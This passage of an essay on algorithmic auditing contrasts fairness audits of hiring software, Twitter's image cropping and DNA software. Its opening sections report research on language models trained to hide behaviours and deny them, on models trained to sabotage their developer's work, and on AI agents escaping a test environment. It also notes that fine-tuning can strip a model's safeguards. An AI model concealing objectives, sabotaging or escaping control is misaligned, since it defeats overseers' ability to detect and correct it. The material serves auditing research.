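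Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a different language model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and found that the two unusual prompts almost never worked. Using a sparse autoencoder, they did find one feature that was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, which suggests that these habits share a mechanism. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and no team had to find it without knowing the answer, so it might not help a real auditor much.

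This use of "audit" has little in common with an audit study or a conformity check. The auditor has to discover the model's objective, without a chosen trait to test or a written standard to check against.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* is the main follow-up of 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and their co-authors gave each of 56 versions of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The table gives its average success rate with some of these sets of tools.

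| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Many texts, written by a helper program, for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Many conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Many replies that the model had to finish from a given opening | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9 |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3 |

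The three best tools need no knowledge of the model's internal activity. They worked much less well when the investigator had to write the prompts itself, which it often didn't do. The change meant to make models honest worsened the results, because models then admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator spent time on those. Examining internal activity helped in some cases. The investigator discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with two of the tools that supplied many prompts.

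These results aren't directly comparable with those of the earlier game, in which inside access was so important, because the investigator in *AuditBench* could not search the training data. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51 per cent for the easiest type of model to 22 per cent for the hardest, on which no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. Neither experiment is enough to establish which form of access auditors need most.

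Tools have since improved. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59 per cent success rate on the same set of models for a method that trains models to describe what they have learned, against 53 per cent for the next-best method compared. But some of the models may lack the behaviour they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models and found that only seven reliably showed it. The screening used a smaller language model as its control, so the result probably has little bearing on the larger models behind the figures in the table.

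The greater concern is that skill at these games may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. Researchers add the hidden behaviours through brief, narrow training, which can leave obvious traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours would help with naturally occurring ones.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary practice in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, though not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor with an automated assistant classified all five correctly within two hours. The assistant's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The assistant had recorded clear examples of sabotage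 by the other two, but these were lost in the summary of about 2,100 conversations per audit. The human found them by reading the most suspicious conversations.

Outside investigators seldom get good access to the systems they study. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

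### From an explanation to a finding of wrongdoing

Crandall had explained to Congress why SABRE favoured American's flights, so nobody needed reverse engineering to find out. He thought the favouritism was a fair reward for building the system. A regulator needed a rule about competition to call it wrong, and the duty to disclose the ranking criteria was not such a rule. An airline could have disclosed a biased criterion in full and kept using it. Sandvig and colleagues note that earlier regulations had gone further and specified which variables a system could use to sort flights. An auditor could have compared the disclosed criteria with that list.

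Liu and Yang's experiment shows how much the results can depend on the standard for counting a fault. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that they could check, and 60 per cent failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the problems that failed were real features of the models, such as a small jump in predicted risk at a certain age, but were too small to count. Only 15 per cent of the 1,089 were not found in the models at all. With a lower threshold, many of the reports that failed would have counted as correct.

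People may also disagree about which behaviour is a fault. One of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* is withholding information from users who might harm animals. An auditor can establish that a model does this, but some users would object to it and others would approve. If the developer's published rules for the model cover the case, they could settle whether the behaviour is a fault.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a process in which a body such as a court, a regulator or the public can demand information, discuss it with those responsible, judge them and impose a penalty. An explanation of how a system decides supplies that information. If an auditor proves that an employer's program takes points off for certain postcodes, this could be strong evidence of a violation in Illinois, which bans using postcodes as a proxy. Where no such rule exists, the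 same explanation would be only the start of a disparate impact case.

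## When audits of the same system disagree

An employer who commissions several audits of one hiring program may receive both a favorable report and a highly critical one. Either the auditors disagree about the facts, or they answered different questions. If they answered different questions, their findings can be far apart even when nobody has made a mistake.

### One invented program, six results

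The figures in this example are invented. A hiring program scores 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It doesn't receive their names, and it gives a lot of weight to unbroken employment. The table shows whom it selected, assuming the auditors somehow know who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 350 | 170 |
| Qualified and rejected | 150 | 130 |
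| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 70 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 450 | 630 |
| All selected | 400 | 240 |

The employer then asks for six audits.

| Question | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does a decision change when only the name changes? | The auditor swaps names and no decision changes | No response to names |
| Is one group selected less often? | The program selects 40% of A and 24% of B, an impact ratio of 0.60 | Well below four-fifths |
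| Is the program right equally often? | It is right about 80% of each group, and its false positive rate is 10% in each | Equal |
| Does it miss qualified people equally often? | It rejects 30% of the qualified applicants in A and 43% in B | Worse for B |
| Did everyone face the announced rule? | Re-running the registered version reproduces 1,970 of the 2,000 decisions | 30 decisions need explaining |
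| How does the program decide? | An imitation model shows that employment gaps drive the scores | An explanation, not a pass or a fail |

All six results are true of the same 2,000 applications, so none of them contradict each other, though some pairs appear to.

The name test and the impact ratio are the most obvious pair of audits that disagree, possibly because employment gaps are acting as a proxy for group B. The imitation model suggests this explanation, and an auditor could confirm it by counting the employment gaps in each group.

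The program is equally accurate for both groups, making 200 mistakes in each, but it rejects a larger share of the qualified people in B. In A, it rejects 150 of the 500 qualified applicants (30%) and selects 50 unqualified ones. In B, it rejects 130 of the 300 qualified applicants (about 43%) and selects 70 unqualified ones.

The impact ratio only partly reflects the program's mistakes. A perfect program would select all 500 qualified people in A and all 300 in B, and its impact ratio would also be 0.60. If the real program had missed only 30 per cent of the qualified people in B, as it did in A, it would have selected 40 more of them and the ratio would have been 0.70. The program's higher miss rate in B therefore accounts for 40 of the 160 fewer selections there than in A. The other 120 come from the smaller number of qualified applicants in B, which depends on how somebody defined "qualified".

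The 30 decisions that the registered version does not reproduce cannot explain the low ratio either. Even if all 30 were rejections of people in B whom the registered version would have selected, adding them would raise B's total only to 270 and the ratio to 0.68. The decisions could still matter a good deal to those 30 people. A recruiter who could see the names may have overruled the program, and swapping names inside the program would not reveal that.

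Two auditors contradict each other only if they give different answers to the same question about the same thing. For example, if one counted 240 selections in group B and the other counted 300 from the same records, at least one of them would be wrong.

### HireVue: what the auditor examined and what the company announced

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. In spring 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. The software scored each candidate in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked the candidates. The top candidates went on to an in-person interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and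 a human reviewer considered the rest.

The auditors relied mainly on interviews with HireVue's staff, one of its clients, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations that represented minority and neurodivergent candidates. They asked each, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" They then arranged the concerns in a grid, discussed with HireVue which were the most serious, read the company's documents on how it tested its models, and drew up lists of things to fix.

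This approach revealed at least one problem. HireVue set aside videos with too little content for a human to score, and it did so more often for some ethnic groups than for others. The main reason was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often it set candidates aside. ORCAA does not report whether those candidates then scored well or badly.

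ORCAA describes HireVue's checks for adverse impact in some detail, including the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance. It also states that HireVue ensures every assessment meets the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, sex and age, but it gives no selection rate for any group, so a reader can't check this. ORCAA openly acknowledges other limits: that this was "not a comprehensive audit", that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that it had taken the company's word on which fixes were finished.

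HireVue published the results in January 2021 and highlighted one finding, that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In ORCAA's report, that sentence begins with "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones it had audited. HireVue's press release (2021) changed this to "[HireVue] assessments". In *Industry leadership*, the company's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), put "The HireVue assessments" inside the quotation marks, as if ORCAA had written it. Both announcements did say that the audit concerned early-career candidates, but they also called the audited case "representative", which ORCAA had warned it might not be.

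Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit, and points out that ORCAA did not independently analyse the company's data or directly evaluate its models. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied the misrepresentation, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Zuloaga adds that ORCAA itself had asked to focus on a single use and that HireVue had not limited its access. O'Neil said she could not comment.

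The two sides agree on most of the facts. Zuloaga did not dispute that ORCAA had left the code and training data unexamined. They disagree about whether the case was representative. Zuloaga maintained that it overlapped substantially with what most candidates take, and HireVue could have largely settled the point by publishing how many candidates take each kind of assessment. HireVue also said the report was public, while Brookings complained of a nondisclosure agreement. Each was partly right, since anyone could read the report after signing a legal agreement, according to VentureBeat.

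Most of the disagreement was about which question an audit should answer. ORCAA had asked what might go wrong and for whom, and interviews are a sensible way to find out. The critics wanted an independent measurement of how the software treated each group, which interviews cannot provide. HireVue's announcement encouraged readers to think ORCAA had answered the critics' question too.

ORCAA considered accuracy only in the narrow sense of whether the models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. It concluded that they did, but that doesn't show whether people with high scores do the job well.

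Another audit shows that the human scores were not a very firm standard either. HireVue (2020) commissioned it from the industrial psychologist Richard Landers, who examined whether the company followed professional standards for employment tests. In a process closer to an accountant's audit, Landers spent 18 hours on meetings and documents and judged that HireVue generally followed best practice. But agreement between the human reviewers ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on the trait, where 1 is perfect agreement. Landers thought this somewhat low, though he acknowledged that published figures for other interviews might not be comparable. A model that predicts the reviewers' average score well can be only as good a guide to a candidate's adaptability as that average is.

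Some of the figures the critics wanted appeared later because of New York City's law on hiring software. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023) covers people who applied in 2021 and 2022. For adaptability scores in jobs for interns and new graduates, the impact ratio for women was 0.95, and the lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.92.

DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024) covers applicants from 2022 to 2024 and reports results at two cut-offs. At the lower cut-off, which separates the bottom tier from the rest, every racial group had a ratio of at least 0.82. At the higher one, which separates the top tier from the rest, the ratio was 0.79 for Asian applicants and 0.77 for people of two or more races. Whether the assessment meets the four-fifths rule therefore depends on which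 cut-off an employer uses.

DCI separately averages selection rates and impact ratios across employers, which can produce strange results for small groups. At the lower cut-off, the 16 men of two or more races had the lowest selection rate of any combination of race and sex, 50 per cent, but also the highest impact ratio, 1.67.

The ratios of 0.77 and 0.79 are the kind of evidence readers needed in 2021 to judge whether the software treated groups alike, and ORCAA's report contained no such evidence. The ratios do not prove ORCAA wrong, because they describe later applicants and perhaps later versions of the models. Also, under the company's own test, as ORCAA describes it, a ratio slightly below 0.8 counts as inconclusive if two other measures of the gap are small enough.

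### Twitter: from 200 pairs of faces to 10,000

In 2018 Twitter began using a program to crop posted photographs for previews. The program predicted how likely a viewer was to look at each part of a picture, then cropped the picture around the point with the highest score. If a tall picture had one face at the top and another at the bottom, the preview might show only one of them.

Twitter had tested the program for bias before releasing it. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that staff put two faces in one picture, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black people or men and women, and found no evidence of racial or gender bias. The company published this description only after users had run their own tests, and called the delay an oversight.

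Tony Arcieri, a programmer, ran the best-known of those tests in September 2020. According to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020), he posted a very tall image with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever man was on top. Changing the colour of a tie made no difference, but inverting the colours of the whole image reversed the result. Another user found that a photograph of Obama with a brighter smile also reversed it.

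Others got different results. *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020) reports that the German broadcaster DW tested photos of a Black and a white footballer, then of a Black and a white actor, and that the program cropped out the white man both times. The researcher Vinay Prabhu tested 92 pairs, and the program chose the white face 40 times and the Black face 52 times. A program equally likely to choose either face would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. In VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*, Prabhu worried that people would treat his result as proof that the program was not racist.

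Twitter's researchers then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They used about 2,800 photographs of Black and white celebrities and drew 10,000 random pairs for each combination of groups. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarises the results as an "8% difference from demographic parity" in favour of women and a 4 per cent difference in favour of white people. At parity, each face has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, so the program chose the woman in about 58 per cent of pairs and the white person in about 54 per cent. The impact ratios are 0.72 for men and 0.85 for Black people. The program would therefore fail the four-fifths rule on sex and pass it on race, although the rule was not written for photographs.

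The first of Twitter's two tests for racial bias was too small to detect it reliably, so the two results do not contradict each other, even though they seem to. If a program really chooses the white face 54 per cent of the time, a standard significance test on 200 pairs will miss the bias about four times in five. If the rate is 58 per cent, the test will miss it about two times in five. Twitter would have needed roughly 1,200 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the racial gap. Its first result was therefore weak evidence that the program was fair.

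DW's and Arcieri's results also fit the later figures, because at a rate of 54 per cent the program would still choose the Black face in nearly half of all pairs. Arcieri's test is weaker evidence than it looks. Obama and McConnell are only one pair, and repeating the test with the same two photographs adds little because the program always crops the same picture in the same way. When users changed a tie or a smile, they were trying to find out why the program had chosen one face over another, which is a question for reverse engineering rather than for measuring an average.

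A factual disagreement remains about how strongly the program favoured white faces. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining two, the program's preference among men switched to Black faces. They suspected that lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds common in their photographs, and noted that Prabhu's pairs, in which the program chose Black faces more often, had white backgrounds. They called this explanation speculative.

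Later evidence fits it badly. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane joined pairs of studio portraits, separated by white space, in the same tall format as Arcieri's image. They chose portraits with similar lighting and neutral expressions from the collection Prabhu had used for the 92 pairs, and tested 500 pairs for each combination of groups. The table compares their results with Twitter's.

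| Pair | White face chosen, celebrity photographs (%) | White face chosen, studio portraits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White man and Black man | 52 | 59 |
| White woman and Black woman | 57 | 82 |
| White woman and Black man | 64 | 90 |

Given pairs of white men and Black women, the program chose the women 256 times and the men 244 times. The gaps in the other pairings are far too large to blame on chance, and they are hard to reconcile with Prabhu's earlier 40:52 result. Prabhu and colleagues warn that a small change in a picture's shape, lighting or background could radically alter the results, and that a company could exploit this to get whatever answer it wanted.

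Asking for a single figure for the program's racial bias therefore makes little sense, because each figure applies to one collection of pictures arranged in one way. Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, but it covers only chance variation in which pairs were drawn from their own photographs, which included just 213 of white women. It does not show how much the result would change with a different collection of photographs.

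Users had also complained that the program cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads. Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of each sex and found that the crop missed the head in at most three of each, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues found body-focused crops in 138 of 336 pictures of women, or 41 per cent. They had chosen full-length photographs from red-carpet events with logos in the background, because the complaints involved such pictures.

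Both rates can be correct, and the two teams broadly agree that the cause was the high scores the program gave to text and logos. But Yee and colleagues thought this did not excuse the program, since someone who sees a picture of a woman without her head cannot know that a logo was responsible.

None of these tests covered everyone who might be affected. In August 2021, Collier reported in *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* that the program also tended to ignore people with white or grey hair, people in headscarves and people in wheelchairs. An auditor who compares only Black and white faces, or only men's and women's, cannot detect these biases.

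Yee and colleagues argued that adjusting Twitter's program to choose each group half the time would not be enough, because the meaning of a crop depends on what the picture is about. Cutting a dark-skinned person out of a photograph of software engineers is different from cutting the same person out of a photograph of criminals, but both count the same in a selection rate. A perfectly balanced program would also leave users unable to choose how they or their friends appeared. In May 2021 Twitter began showing most photographs in full to all its users, having concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people".

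## Whether audits can be compared before their purpose is stated

Twitter's researchers and their critics tested different photographs, so it makes little sense to ask which team ran the better audit. Vecchione and colleagues write more generally that it is "difficult to discuss the relative merits of different approaches to audits" while the purpose is under-specified. They give this as a reason for confining the rest of their paper to discrimination, and don't defend it further. Yet experts often rank audit methods, and two disputes about black-box testing at first seem to be about which method is best.

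### Missed violations and false alarms

An auditor who passes or flags systems has a miss rate, the share of violating systems she passes, and a false alarm rate, the share of acceptable systems she flags. Neither rate is defined until someone has said what counts as a violation.

Suppose 100 employers each use a different hiring program. Ten of the programs change an applicant's score when the name changes, 40 have an impact ratio below 0.8, and five are in both groups. One auditor tests the programs by swapping names, another compares selection rates, and neither makes a measurement mistake. The table shows their error rates under two definitions of a violation.

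| | Violation: the score responds to names | Violation: the impact ratio is below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor who swaps names | Misses 0%, false alarms 0% | Misses 88%, false alarms 8% |
| Auditor who compares selection rates | Misses 50%, false alarms 39% | Misses 0%, false alarms 0% |

Even when the violation has been named, it is sometimes impossible to say which audit method is better without knowing how the results will be used. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies commit the violation, and an auditor can choose between two methods of finding them. Method A misses 10 per cent of the violators and flags 20 per cent of the innocent companies, giving 10 misses and 180 false alarms. Method B misses 30 per cent and flags 5 per cent, giving 30 misses and 45 false alarms. Method A has 20 fewer misses but 135 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does more than 6.75 times as much harm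 as a false alarm. A regulator deciding which companies to inspect might accept the extra false alarms, but a newspaper about to name the flagged companies probably should not.

Some audits can be ranked without knowing their purpose, but most of the choices auditors face depend on it. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision if and only if someone could simulate the second experiment's result from the first's. An auditor with white-box access can run any black-box test, so she is never worse off if the extra access costs nothing. But nobody can work out selection rates from the results of swapping names, or the reverse, so neither method is better for every purpose. An audit can also be useless for any purpose that concerns the tool, as the New York City audit was, because its applicants' scores came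 from a random number generator.

### Whether black-box testing is the weakest method

Kroll and colleagues write that computer scientists have shown black-box evaluation to be the "least powerful" of the available methods for understanding and verifying a system's behavior. A tester can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a program may treat an untried input differently from an almost identical one she tried. When she does find a difference, she can't tell whether the programmers wrote a special case, the two inputs fall on either side of an ordinary boundary, or the rule is too sensitive to small changes.

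Kroll and colleagues also base their case against testing on a theorem by Henry Rice, who proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem limits code analysis as well as testing, so they want designers to build programs so that their important properties can be proved.

The legal scholar Pauline Kim replies that bias often arises outside the code. The training data may record prejudiced decisions, or the employer may have chosen a poor measure of success. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an employer whose hiring program wrongly rates women as weak candidates could hire some low-rated candidates at random, see how they perform and update the program. Kim says this could work if the program is simply mistaken about women. But if prejudiced supervisors judge the new employees, or if harassment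 makes it harder for women to do their jobs well, the new data will seem to confirm the low ratings. Kim concludes that only actual outcomes can show whether a system has discriminatory effects.

Most of this dispute disappears once each side's purpose is clear. Kroll and colleagues want a guarantee that a program has a specified property on every input, while Kim wants to know how a decision process treats the people who actually encounter it. For her purpose, it hardly matters that nobody can test every input. A random sample of 10,000 applicants would show the overall selection rate to within about one percentage point, however many applications are possible. The same sample would be nearly useless for finding a rule that favours one person among 15 million, because the chance of including that person would be only 1 in 1,500.

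Volkswagen's diesel cars illustrate both positions. The company designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, so a black-box test in the laboratory gave a false result. Researchers then exposed the excess pollution with another black-box test, measuring the exhaust on the road, where emissions mattered, without reading any code.

Kim concedes that comparing outcomes will not identify the cause of a disparity, and calls designing for fairness from the start "by far the preferable practice". Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their technical tools are less robust for preventing discrimination than for proving procedural regularity. They still disagree, partly about how far to trust good design without checking the results and partly about the law.

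### *Ricci* and what an employer may do with a finding

Kroll and colleagues doubted that an employer could always act lawfully on an audit that found a disparate impact. Their doubt came from the 2009 Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven had set promotion exams for firefighters, told them what to study and given them three months to prepare. Based on the results, virtually all the promotions would have gone to white candidates, although many candidates were Black or Hispanic. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and discarded the results, and firefighters who had expected promotion sued.

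The Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment unless the city had "a strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate impact case, and it found that the city had no such basis. In passages that Kim quotes, Kroll and colleagues infer that the law may bar users of algorithms from correcting discrimination "after the fact", and that it is therefore safest to design against discrimination at the outset.

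Kim considers this a misreading. New Haven had taken an opportunity away from identifiable people who had relied on the announced procedure. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had hired someone to record the study materials for him, and another candidate had given up a part-time job to study. She contrasts them with applicants to a company that fills call-centre jobs every month. After several months, the company notices that its program disproportionately rejects racial minorities, and it changes the program for future applicants. Those applicants don't lose a result they have already earned, and they couldn't have prepared for a secret formula.

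Two later cases support her. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white officer with the top score on an old promotion exam sued after the city adopted a new one. The court rejected his claim and said it would have done so even if the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results. In *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon* (2010), a promotion list expired while the city's lawyers were reviewing complaints about it. The court found no discrimination against a white firefighter near the top of the list.

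These rulings make Kim's reading persuasive for changes that affect only future applicants, though both rulings concern public-service promotion exams rather than software. The warning by Kroll and colleagues still applies to an employer that has scored a group of applicants, seen the racial pattern and wants to rescore them under a new rule. Rescoring them would also breach procedural regularity, because the employer would be choosing the rule after learning whom it would affect.

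Stating each audit's purpose shows that a finding is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it in time, though it doesn't settle this legal disagreement. For example, an audit halfway through a hiring round might come too late to help the current applicants but early enough to help the next ones.

### Whether an auditor needs to see inside

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, who does black-box audits for a living and whose consultancy audited HireVue, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She responded to five of their criticisms one by one.

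| Criticism of black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| The auditor has to guess which inputs to try | She uses records of how the system treated real people |
| She can't study the system's components separately | An auditor decides whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass tests for discrimination despite biased reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
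| Explanations obtained from outside are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so test for harm |
| The results offer little help with repairs | Repair is another job, and an auditor who also did it would have a conflict of interest |

The reply about inputs depends partly on a different meaning of "black box". Casper and colleagues use the term for an auditor who can only send a system queries and examine the answers. O'Neil gets historical records from the company that uses the system, sometimes because a regulator insists. An auditor limited to queries would not have these records, but the "outside-the-box" access that Casper and colleagues recommend includes details of how a company deploys its system and seems broad enough to cover them. Both sides therefore want more than query access.

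Historical records are good evidence about harm that has already happened to many people. O'Neil gives the example of Black patients harmed by Optum's health-care score. An auditor could measure that harm without seeing how the score worked. But records can't include an attack that nobody has tried, and an unreleased model has no records.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by random sampling. If an auditor examines 10,000 randomly chosen records and finds no failures of a certain kind, she can be 95 per cent confident that they occur in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. A model that answers a million requests a day could still fail almost 300 times a day. That rate might be tolerable for clumsy sentences, but not for usable advice on making a weapon.

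White-box access lets an auditor search for such failures more directly. She can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the model's output, and keep changing the input in whichever direction brings the model closer to failing. She can also train the model further. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safeguards. A model that refuses every harmful request in a black-box test may therefore still have dangerous abilities.

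The two sides still disagree about what counts as good evidence for untested cases. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use that activity to tell the two groups apart, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not flatter them in other conversations. O'Neil would instead keep testing what the system does.

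Stating an audit's purpose will not show which of these approaches is better, because they are competing ways to answer the same question. Researchers could compare the approaches by planting faults and seeing which auditors find them, but experiments of this kind with hidden behaviours in language models have so far had mixed results.

O'Neil has a point about repairs, because an auditor who also sells them has a reason to find problems, particularly ones she can fix. But that doesn't justify withholding a cause she has found. The company may need to know the cause to fix the problem, as it did with the health-care score.

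*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a position between the two. It argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, partly because this provides evidence about the specific system in use, and considers in which contexts an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, recommending more access when people want more scrutiny. They also ask auditors to report what access they had, so that readers can interpret the results.

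### Virtues that every audit might share

If some qualities improve every audit, people could compare audits by those qualities without first agreeing on a purpose. Independence is the obvious candidate. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want an AI company's lead auditors to own no shares in it, and they want research into ways of paying auditors that do not make them dependent on the company. Disclosure is another candidate, because publishing an audit's data and methods lets other people look for mistakes.

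Independence and transparency make an audit's result more believable, but they don't change what the audit measures. An independent auditor who swaps the names on CVs and publishes all her data has still not measured selection rates. How much of each is appropriate also varies. Disclosing the details too early would spoil an audit study of employers or a test of a secret model. The community groups that surveyed their own towns in the 1940s valued the participation of people who were far from neutral about the results.

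Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, suggest a more ambitious common measure. Under their definition, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* uses, an assessment against "articulated expectations" is an audit only if it aims at accountability. If all audits share that aim, people could rank them by whether anyone had to answer for the results.

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by regulators, journalists, campaigners, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to accountability. Work by Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, often led to major changes, including the withdrawal of the algorithm that the English exam regulator Ofqual had used to grade A levels. Microsoft withdrew a dataset of celebrities' faces after an investigation by the *Financial Times*. The effects of academic audits were often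 unclear, and they seldom mentioned accountability as a goal. The word "accountability" appeared in 14 per cent of the abstracts of studies that audited products, models or algorithms, while some form of "bias" appeared in 32.5 per cent.

A campaigner choosing where to spend money can reasonably judge audits by their consequences. But an audit's consequences are a poor measure of whether it is correct, because they also depend on publicity, legal powers and the company's willingness to change. A mistaken audit can force a company to withdraw a good system, and a regulator's accurate finding that a bank has not broken the law may lead to no reform.

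The definition also leaves most of the purpose open, because the "articulated expectations" can be anything from a vague set of principles to a fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule. Somebody still has to say which expectations apply. Kun likewise concludes from the paper that an audit needs a statement of the problem and the goal as well as a description of its methods. Briana Vecchione co-wrote both the 2021 paper and this one, and the two are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

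### Harms that nobody specified

An auditor who looks only for a violation defined in advance may overlook a worse one. Birhane and colleagues describe an early stage of auditing called "harms discovery", in which auditors work out what to look for, often by listening to the people affected. One team they cite held workshops with families and front-line staff who had dealt with child welfare algorithms. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about penetration testers, who are hired by companies to break into the companies' own computer systems. These testers look for unexpected ways in rather than only checking a list of requirements. Auditors who search language models for hidden objectives work similarly.

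This is a good objection to fixing every detail at the start, but exploration still has a purpose, which is to produce suspicions worth testing. The explorer usually can't calculate a miss rate, because nobody has a complete list of the faults she might have found. She can also easily raise false alarms. If she makes 20 independent comparisons on a harmless system and treats any result with a probability below 5 per cent as suspicious, she has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

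After her search, she therefore needs to test for a stated violation on fresh data. AdFisher's designers similarly looked for differences in one set of browsers and checked them in another. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope of an audit as problems emerge. An auditor can do this and still state a purpose if she records when and why she changed the question.

### Choosing a purpose that is easy to meet

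A company can also define an audit's purpose clearly but so narrowly that the system is bound to pass. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* shows how little an audit may need to cover in a field where a system's results can help send people to prison. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, including mixtures from several people. The software calculates how many times more likely the DNA findings would be if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. The makers of one such program, STRmix, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

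Each laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases, and the standard ASB 018, published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. The researchers examined five reports on STRmix from four American laboratories and found that all five could count as compliant, but none achieved what the standard was meant to ensure.

One problem was choosing whether to test the software alone or together with the analyst. The reliability of a result in court depends on both, because the analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample. Two laboratories gave the software the true number when they measured its error rates. A third used estimates from its analysts, who underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. The laboratory noted that several of its false negatives involved such underestimates.

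The reports also lacked a clear test of success. ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" accuracy but not to say how accurate the software has to be. One laboratory found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". None of the laboratories used the errors they found to rule out particular types of DNA sample, although the researchers regard setting such limits as a central aim of the standard. Judges may still find compliance reassuring. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated a program's compliance with standards, including those of the body that issued ASB 018, as a reason to admit its results.

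The study is not evidence that any laboratory chose a narrow test in order to pass. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only one claims to comply with it. The researchers also read ambiguous requirements in the laboratories' favour, because they wanted to know what the standard would permit. They ask whether the standard's designers meant to improve existing practice or to make it look legitimate, but leave the question open.

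A detailed statement of purpose makes a narrow purpose easier to criticise, though stating a purpose cannot make it a good one, as New York City's law on hiring software also shows. If a laboratory writes that it tested the software with the true number of contributors, a defence lawyer can point out that the analyst in her client's case had to guess it. The standard did not state its goals explicitly, so the researchers had to write them out before they could identify the gaps.

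### Matching the level of assurance to the motive

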